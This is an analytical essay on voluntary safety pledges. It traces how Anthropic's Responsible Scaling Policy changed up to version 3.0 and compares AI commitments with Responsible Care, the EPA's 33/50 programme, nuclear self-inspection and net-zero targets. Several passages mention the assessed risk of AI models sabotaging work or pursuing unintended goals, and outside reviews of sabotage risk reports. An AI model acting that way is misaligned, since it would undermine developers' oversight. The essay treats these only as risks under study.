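In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand, arguing that the dangers it was meant to address did not mainly involve employees stealing model weights. The technical reasons may have been good, but the company loosened this requirement just before it first put level 3 safeguards into effect that same month.

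### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the three main versions.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training, delay release | Try interim measures, then withdraw the model or pause | No general promise to pause |
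| If rivals are careless | No change, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain cases |
| Defence against theft by states | Left for a later level | Expected for models that can automate AI research | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap |

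Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to maintain level 3 protections, including the filters, against chemical and biological misuse. In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic explains what dangers its models pose, how well the safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on, though the company calls them "not hard commitments".

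One less noticed change was to the policy's thresholds for AI research ability. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public still had some of the analysis, but the company was no longer obliged to provide it at the lower threshold.

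Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, requires the company to say so if it has cut material from a public report. It also narrows the group of employees who must receive the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

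### What the promise achieved and where it failed

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that over the first two and a half years the policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that the level 3 safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what a company did, because the policy required a specific safeguard and Anthropic built it. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic, and nobody knows what filters the company would have built without the policy.

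Anthropic also credits its example with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had one by early 2026. It is hard to tell how much of this was imitation, because rivals may have been responding to the evaluation group METR or to governments as much as to Anthropic. Anthropic had itself borrowed from a framework that METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges that the British government was also asking for such policies.

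Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. This mostly failed, partly because it was hard to tell whether a model had reached one. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but the possibility that its models had crossed a threshold was a weak argument for asking everyone else to stop.

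Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and federal policy came to favour competitiveness over safety. California, New York and the European Union began to require safety frameworks, but Anthropic still thought that one company could not provide some safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

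The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a ruinous pause, testers would be under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the change. Pause commitments generally have this weakness when the company that would have to pause also judges whether a pause is due.

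Anthropic adopted Level 3 safeguards as it had promised, despite some expense and inconvenience. Keeping the promise at the next level might have meant losing its place among the leading developers, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it. A commitment with no legal penalty can lead a company to accept a moderate loss, but this case gives little reason to expect a company to keep such a commitment when the loss would be very large.

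### Was the promise ever binding?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas publishing a report that admits to high risk will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

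Williams and Freund changed their minds partly by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it should press harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

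Critics accuse Anthropic of having presented the promise as more binding than it was, and Anthropic's own statements support them. In its 2023 statement on the British proposals, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In May 2025, seven months after the exception in case rivals were careless was added, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote.

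Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, but they are less troubled because, in their view, the commitment was always conditional. That description fits the 2024 text better than the original, whose only exception was for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could fairly reply that it said from the start that it would revise the policy. But if a company can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome, employees, customers and governments should treat the promise as a statement of the company's current intentions.

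### The Seoul commitments and the rivals' clauses

The Seoul commitments of May 2024, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also included a promise to pause. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

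Not all signatories even published the framework they had promised. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed as Zhipu AI, still had not published one two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts assess AI companies. The reviewers also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

The companies that did publish frameworks made room for competition in different ways:

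- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 treats some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. It warns that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
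- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk Meta could not reduce. But the model had to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an ability that other models already offered might not count.

These clauses complicate the fear that rivals would follow Anthropic's retreat in 2026, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had tied their safeguards to competitors' conduct a year earlier. Anthropic had done so before either of them, in its 2024 footnote. The promises had therefore become conditional well before version 3.0 made this obvious. The dates do not show that one company copied another, since all of them faced the same competition.

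In July 2026 the index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views matter more for the grades than for this finding, which anyone can check against the companies' documents. However, the finding groups together quite different changes. OpenAI's clause requires it to explain itself before lowering a safeguard, which is a smaller retreat than removing a promise to pause.

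Despite their weaker pledges, developers judged some models in early 2026 too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic's thresholds can't explain that restraint, because version 3.0 of its policy had removed all mention of cyberattacks. It seems more likely that Anthropic feared an obvious and immediate harm for which it would be blamed.

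The government could also stop a model without relying on a developer's pledge or its view of whether competitors were being careful. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order it suspended within days, citing national security.

### "We stop if the others stop"

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all of these calls were heavily conditional. They required several well-resourced companies in multiple countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and no company promised to go first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

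A conditional promise addresses the free-riding problem. In the earlier example, two developers each gain 1 if both adopt a costly safety measure, but a developer that adopts it alone loses 13 and its rival gains 14. If each promises to adopt the measure only while the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, neither can gain 14 by leaving the other to adopt it alone. Each gets 1 with the deal and 0 without it, so both should sign.

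The deal is much harder to sustain when cheating is hard to see. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat before it profits, and the deal then collapses, leaving both companies at 0. The expected gain from cheating is 14 multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, so honesty is the better choice only if that chance is below 1 in 14. Inspectors would therefore have to catch about 93% of cheats. Similarly, an honest company should sign only if it puts the chance that its rival is secretly cheating below 1 in 14. If cheats who were caught faced a penalty of more than 12, catching half of them would be enough, but voluntary promises carry no penalty.

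AI developers are far from that level of inspection. To verify a pause, an inspector would have to know whether each company had stopped training all its models, including any it had not announced. If the deal also depended on safeguards, the inspector would have to judge whether they worked, and the companies may disagree about what counts as good evidence.

The current version of Anthropic's policy contains two conditional promises to delay, both for models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic warns that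 it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

A race would most likely produce a case between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider pausing. Uncertainty about rivals also makes a pause less likely. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to lower them. Now its promise to match competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about every relevant one, so a single secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from that promise.

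### What outside reviewers could verify

METR has come closer than most outsiders to doing this kind of checking. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, using drafts with and without the passages Anthropic had removed for publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. A conditional pause would need comparable information about several rivals at once. The pilot shows that four of them will give an outsider some access, but it did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

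METR also continued to review Anthropic's own reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 using its own measurements of what the model could do and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic. By May, METR (2026) had published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and an update to that review. METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text when it wrote the update, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinions.

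Public reports alone can leave readers unsure how large a risk is. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In it Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. Anthropic holds all the evidence and finds either rating plausible, so readers of the public version can hardly determine which is right.

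Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers judge whether the passages cut from the public version of the report matter to their disagreements with it. They may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information, but they can't order a delay. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only for the most capable models when the company has cut important material from the public report, or when the trust asks for it.

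### The antitrust suit

Even with good inspection, companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money.

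The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support.

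These are allegations, and public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But a pause that companies could rely on would need something like a contract, with shared terms, inspections and a common stopping date. These features would make a conditional promise more credible, but also easier to attack as a deal between competitors. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the court decides, the threat of a suit gives each company's lawyers a reason to advise against precise joint commitments.

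According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. Anthropic and its rivals have been abandoning their promises to slow down on their own. A law that made every developer stop at the same threshold would not require the developers to agree with one another.

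## Older industry pledges: chemicals, toxic emissions and nuclear power

Economists have compared companies that signed older industrial pledges with similar companies that didn't, but nobody has yet done this for AI safety pledges. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have signed a pledge, so researchers can track both groups from before a pledge until years after it. They have used these reports to study the chemical industry's Responsible Care code and the EPA's own 33/50 programme. Nuclear power allows no such comparison because every American operator joined the industry's scheme, but that scheme had much stronger sanctions.

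### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. People did not distinguish between chemical companies, except near the plants. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme, which it required every member to adopt.

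King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code's ten principles and more than 100 management practices told companies what to do but not what to achieve. For example, it called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law often limits how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law now also complicates AI developers' talk of a joint pause.

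King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members made up about a tenth of the companies but owned a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

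Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, whereas the usual worry about pledges is that they attract companies already doing well. A programme full of poor performers can look useless even if it helps them, so King and Lenox compared rates of improvement and allowed for each company's starting point.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. In one of the company-level estimates, non-members' yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' grew by less than 2. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the total alone could have made the code look successful.

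The finding that members did worse is less secure than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few companies had joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The code may also have turned public attention towards companies that had not signed it, and any improvement this prompted in those companies would make members look worse by comparison.

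### A harder test of the same code

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised some of the earlier data. King and Lenox had estimated changes in plant size partly from a production figure that many plants reported badly. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

They also dealt with selection more directly, by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For instance, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If companies with such reasons to join then pollute either more or less at their other plants, membership is the likely cause. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants. If it did, the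 code would tend to look better than it was.

The sample covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Before the correction for selection, member plants emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable non-members. The correction reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any benefit was at best very small.

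The pair's final estimates, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, were worse for the code. In these estimates, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, equivalent to reversing nearly four years of progress at the sample's overall rate of decline of about 4% a year. The size of the harm is uncertain because the two versions differ, but neither shows that the code reduced pollution.

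King and Lenox explain that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership worked as a kind of insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a company could point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Outsiders could not easily tell diligent members from lazy ones, so membership relieved some of the pressure on both, and the lazy ones could cut their efforts.

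King and Lenox also distinguish a shared reputation from a shared resource. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers only if the pollution damages the industry's reputation. Its trade association can protect that reputation by trying to influence public opinion instead of reducing the pollution.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

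The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care concerns accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which would be a reduction of roughly 30% given the members' actual accident rate.

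The larger estimate, 69%, is somewhat doubtful. Slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give the actual rates as 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 others. The 69% estimate assumes that members would have had 4.31 without the code, almost four times the rate of non-members. Members' plants were larger and dirtier, but that may not explain such a big gap. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant fall in fatal accidents. The smaller estimate is more plausible and still amounts to about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

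Signatories promised to reduce both accidents and pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the code might have reduced only accidents because preventing them also saved companies money. An explosion destroys a company's own property, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits. Managers can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety and correcting errors. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and because the law did not restrict several of the pollutants, the company might get no financial return.

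### What certification added

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced an overhaul of Responsible Care. By that year, laws and regulations covered 75% of the scheme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered Lenox's critical research, the industry's representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

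From 2005 the programme's members had to have independent, accredited firms audit their headquarters and plants. They had to complete the first audits by the end of 2007 and then renew their certificates every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for helping the programme achieve its promise.

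Later studies do not show that third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. The published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

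One likely explanation is the scope of the audits, which certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress but did not require its emissions to fall below any particular level. The audits in the White House accord of 2026 have a similar gap.

Auditing a management system may still work in other cases. The council modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Two of the more careful studies of that standard, described in a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others. The chemical industry's certificate also had less to add, because the law already covered most of the original code by the time the certificate was introduced.

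### The 33/50 programme

The 33/50 programme had a much clearer goal than Responsible Care. In 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies chose their own targets, could leave at any time and faced no penalty for failing. In return they received publicity and certificates. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's assurance that joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat participants and non-participants alike.

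The EPA's final record (1999) shows that releases, including waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell 55%, from 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to 672 million in 1995. The country reached the 50% target a year early. Only 13% of eligible companies joined, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 total. Their releases fell 64%, compared with 40% for companies that did not join.

However, the baseline year was three years before the programme began. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that 40% of the reductions up to that point came before the programme existed. Companies outside the programme accounted for 26% of the reductions.

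Participants were already cutting releases faster than other companies before anyone invited them. The table converts the EPA's totals into average yearly rates.

| Fall in releases per year | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, mostly during it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Participants improved their yearly rate by 3.8 percentage points and non-participants improved theirs by 4.9, so by this measure the programme added nothing. The comparison is crude, since it uses only two years of earlier data and does not allow for differences in company size or industry. It would also miss any effect the programme had on invited companies that cut their releases without signing.

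The programme looks more effective when chemicals are compared instead of companies. Before it began, releases of the 17 target chemicals and of other reported chemicals fell at nearly the same pace. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the target chemicals fell by 47% and those of the others by 25%. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and the United States was banning their production under the Montreal Protocol. Without those two, the fall was 40%, still more than for the other chemicals. But the EPA had chosen chemicals it considered a priority, and companies may have expected stricter rules on them whether or not they signed up.

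Companies that missed their pledges could still call themselves participants. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988, 186 fell short. Together they had promised to cut releases by 54 million pounds but cut them by only 14 million, all before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995 their releases rose by about 1%.

### Why economists disagree about 33/50

Economists who have tried to isolate the programme's effect have reached conflicting conclusions. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that chemical companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future liabilities and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. They also found that participants reduced their releases more than non-participants did. Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study of individual plants did not find that joining reduced pollution.

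Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also found no effect. (This is Neha Khanna, not Damon's co-author Madhu Khanna.) A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined and compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. Releases fell, but a plant's own commitment did not affect the size of the drop.

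That design removes many differences between companies that join and companies that don't, but it can miss company-wide effects. If a chief executive signed up and then ordered every plant to cut its releases, the plants without a commitment of their own would improve too, and the comparison would show no effect. The study is therefore better evidence about a plant's additional commitment than about its parent company's commitment.

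In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) included plants whose parent companies had never joined in the comparison group, and found significantly faster reductions among participants. The effect was weaker when they counted participation by company instead of by plant. Vidovic and Khanna had objected to an earlier version of this work because it mixed non-participating plants of companies that had signed with plants of companies that hadn't. The choice of comparison group seems to explain much of the disagreement.

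The programme may have sped up some reductions, but its own figures can't show that it caused most of the 55% fall, because too much of that fall was due to the ozone treaty, cuts made before 1991 and reductions by companies that never joined.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The institute inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. It keeps their reports confidential but shows the ratings to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a utility's insurance costs.

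The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the operators' fear that another serious accident anywhere would threaten all of them. Companies that share such a fear are still each tempted to free ride, as Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The institute therefore needed a way to deal with an operator that ignored its colleagues.

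The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could refer plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had shown the commission its own assessment of a plant twice in about twenty years. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Referrals were rare, but operators knew that a confidential report could lead to a public order.

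Rees concluded that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He studied its methods in detail, so the evidence about how it worked is good, but the evidence that it reduced risk is much weaker. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. No group of American reactors stayed outside the institute for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience, so safety would probably have improved somewhat without the institute. Severe accidents are also too rare for their absence to prove that the institute reduced the risk.

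### What separates the programmes

The table compares the features that matter most. Responsible Care appears as it was before certification.

| | Responsible Care | 33/50 | Nuclear institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The company itself | Anyone, using mandatory emissions reports | The institute's inspectors |
| Cost of falling short | Expulsion, never used | None | Embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator |
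| Exposure to another member's accident | High | Low | Very high |
| Regulator's role | None in the code | Invited companies to join | Could close a plant |
| Evidence of effect | Probably fewer accidents, no less pollution | Disputed | Favourable, with no comparison group |

Exposure to one another's accidents is not enough to make companies' voluntary programmes work. Chemical companies learned from Bhopal that one member could ruin the reputation of all, yet their code, Responsible Care, did not reduce pollution. Checking is not enough either. The EPA could see which companies had missed their 33/50 targets but took no action against them, and outside audits of Responsible Care had no measurable effect. King, in an article for the Tuck School of Business, argues that effective programmes combine impartial checking with outside pressure, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

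The nuclear institute had both, but it also had an easier task. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that it dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not have to fear losing customers to a less careful utility. Without that risk, the company in the earlier example of a $10 million safety measure would lose $5 million by acting alone, not $13 million. An industry whose members compete harder would need stronger sanctions to get the same result.

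Trade associations are badly placed to impose those sanctions, because antitrust law restricts them and their boards consist of executives from the companies they would have to punish. King and Lenox therefore suggest that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from sparing or harming it. The nuclear institute supplied much of the information and could tell the owner of a dangerous reactor to improve, but it depended on the commission's power to shut the reactor down.

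## Corporate net-zero targets and carbon credits

A corporate climate target, like a 33/50 pledge, gives a percentage and a date, so anyone with reliable emissions figures can check it. By the end of 2022, about 3,900 companies had set targets for cutting greenhouse gases. Many of the earlier targets have since expired, which has let researchers see what companies do when a deadline arrives. The more ambitious targets aim for net zero, which means the company cuts its emissions and cancels out the rest, either by removing the same amount from the air or by paying someone else to cut or remove it.

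### How a target is built

A target needs a base year to measure cuts from, a list of the emissions it covers, an end date and, ideally, interim steps. Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from their own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 from generating the electricity and heat they buy, and Scope 3 from everything else, including suppliers' factories and customers' use of the companies' products.

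The scope, base year and unit of an emissions target each give a company a way to promise less than it seems to. Suppose a carmaker is responsible for 100 units of emissions a year, of which 10 fall under Scopes 1 and 2 and 90 come from its suppliers and the petrol its customers burn. A promise to eliminate Scopes 1 and 2 covers only a tenth of the total. If the company picks as its base an unusually busy year, when those two scopes stood at 12, a 30% cut brings them to 8.4, only 16% below today's level. The company can also promise a 30% cut per car rather than overall. If it then makes 50% more cars, it can meet the target while its Scope 1 and 2 emissions rise from 10 to 10.5.

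Few of today's executives will still be in charge in 2050 to answer for a missed net-zero target. Interim targets for 2030 or 2035 make some of them accountable, unless the company revises the targets as the deadlines approach.

Even an honest company has a lot of freedom in how it counts its emissions. IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026) reports that accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two, enough to make it look like either a leader or a laggard. Scope 3 emissions are the hardest to track. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* warns that a company's Scope 3 totals may not be comparable from one year to the next, because its business model and market share change.

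### Many targets, few complete ones

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 1,246 of 1,957 large listed companies, or 64%, had a net-zero target, up from 417 companies in 2020. Growth has stalled, but few companies have dropped their targets outright. Even in the United States, the share of companies with a target fell from 52% to 51% in a year of political hostility.

The tracker, run by four research groups, also checks whether each target has what a serious one needs, such as a plan and interim goals. Of the companies with net-zero targets, 78% now have a plan for meeting them, up from 69% a year earlier. Only 11% meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria, up from 7%. These roughly 137 companies make up 7% of all those the tracker follows. One common weakness is incomplete coverage of Scope 3 emissions. According to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's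 largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026), 93% of company targets cover Scopes 1 and 2, but only 48% fully cover Scope 3 and another 24% cover part of it.

Counting targets also misses companies that keep a target but weaken its terms. When Net Zero Tracker looked closely at the 50 largest listed companies, it found more of them weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had relaxed their milestones, covered fewer emissions or turned a commitment into an aspiration. Most of these changes have come since the start of 2024, particularly at oil and gas companies and financial institutions. Anthropic changed its safety framework in much the same way, repeatedly revising it without withdrawing it.

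### What happened when targets fell due

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The data came from companies' answers to an annual survey by CDP, which collects climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. On average, the targets called for cutting emissions by about 24%.

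By their own account, 633 of the companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) never said they had met their targets and stopped reporting on them before the final year's results were due. Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had by then set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

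Where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's disclosed emissions, 63% of the vanished targets would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320, the total number of missed targets would be about 290, or 28% of the sample, more than three times the number that companies reported. Not every company that went silent was hiding a failure, since some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. As a group, the silent companies cut emissions about as much as those that reported success. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

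Most companies probably met their targets, which is a better record than critics of voluntary pledges might expect, but this doesn't show that the targets caused the cuts. A company could meet a modest Scope 2 target because its electricity supplier closed a coal plant, and the pandemic lowered many companies' emissions in the year used to judge the targets.

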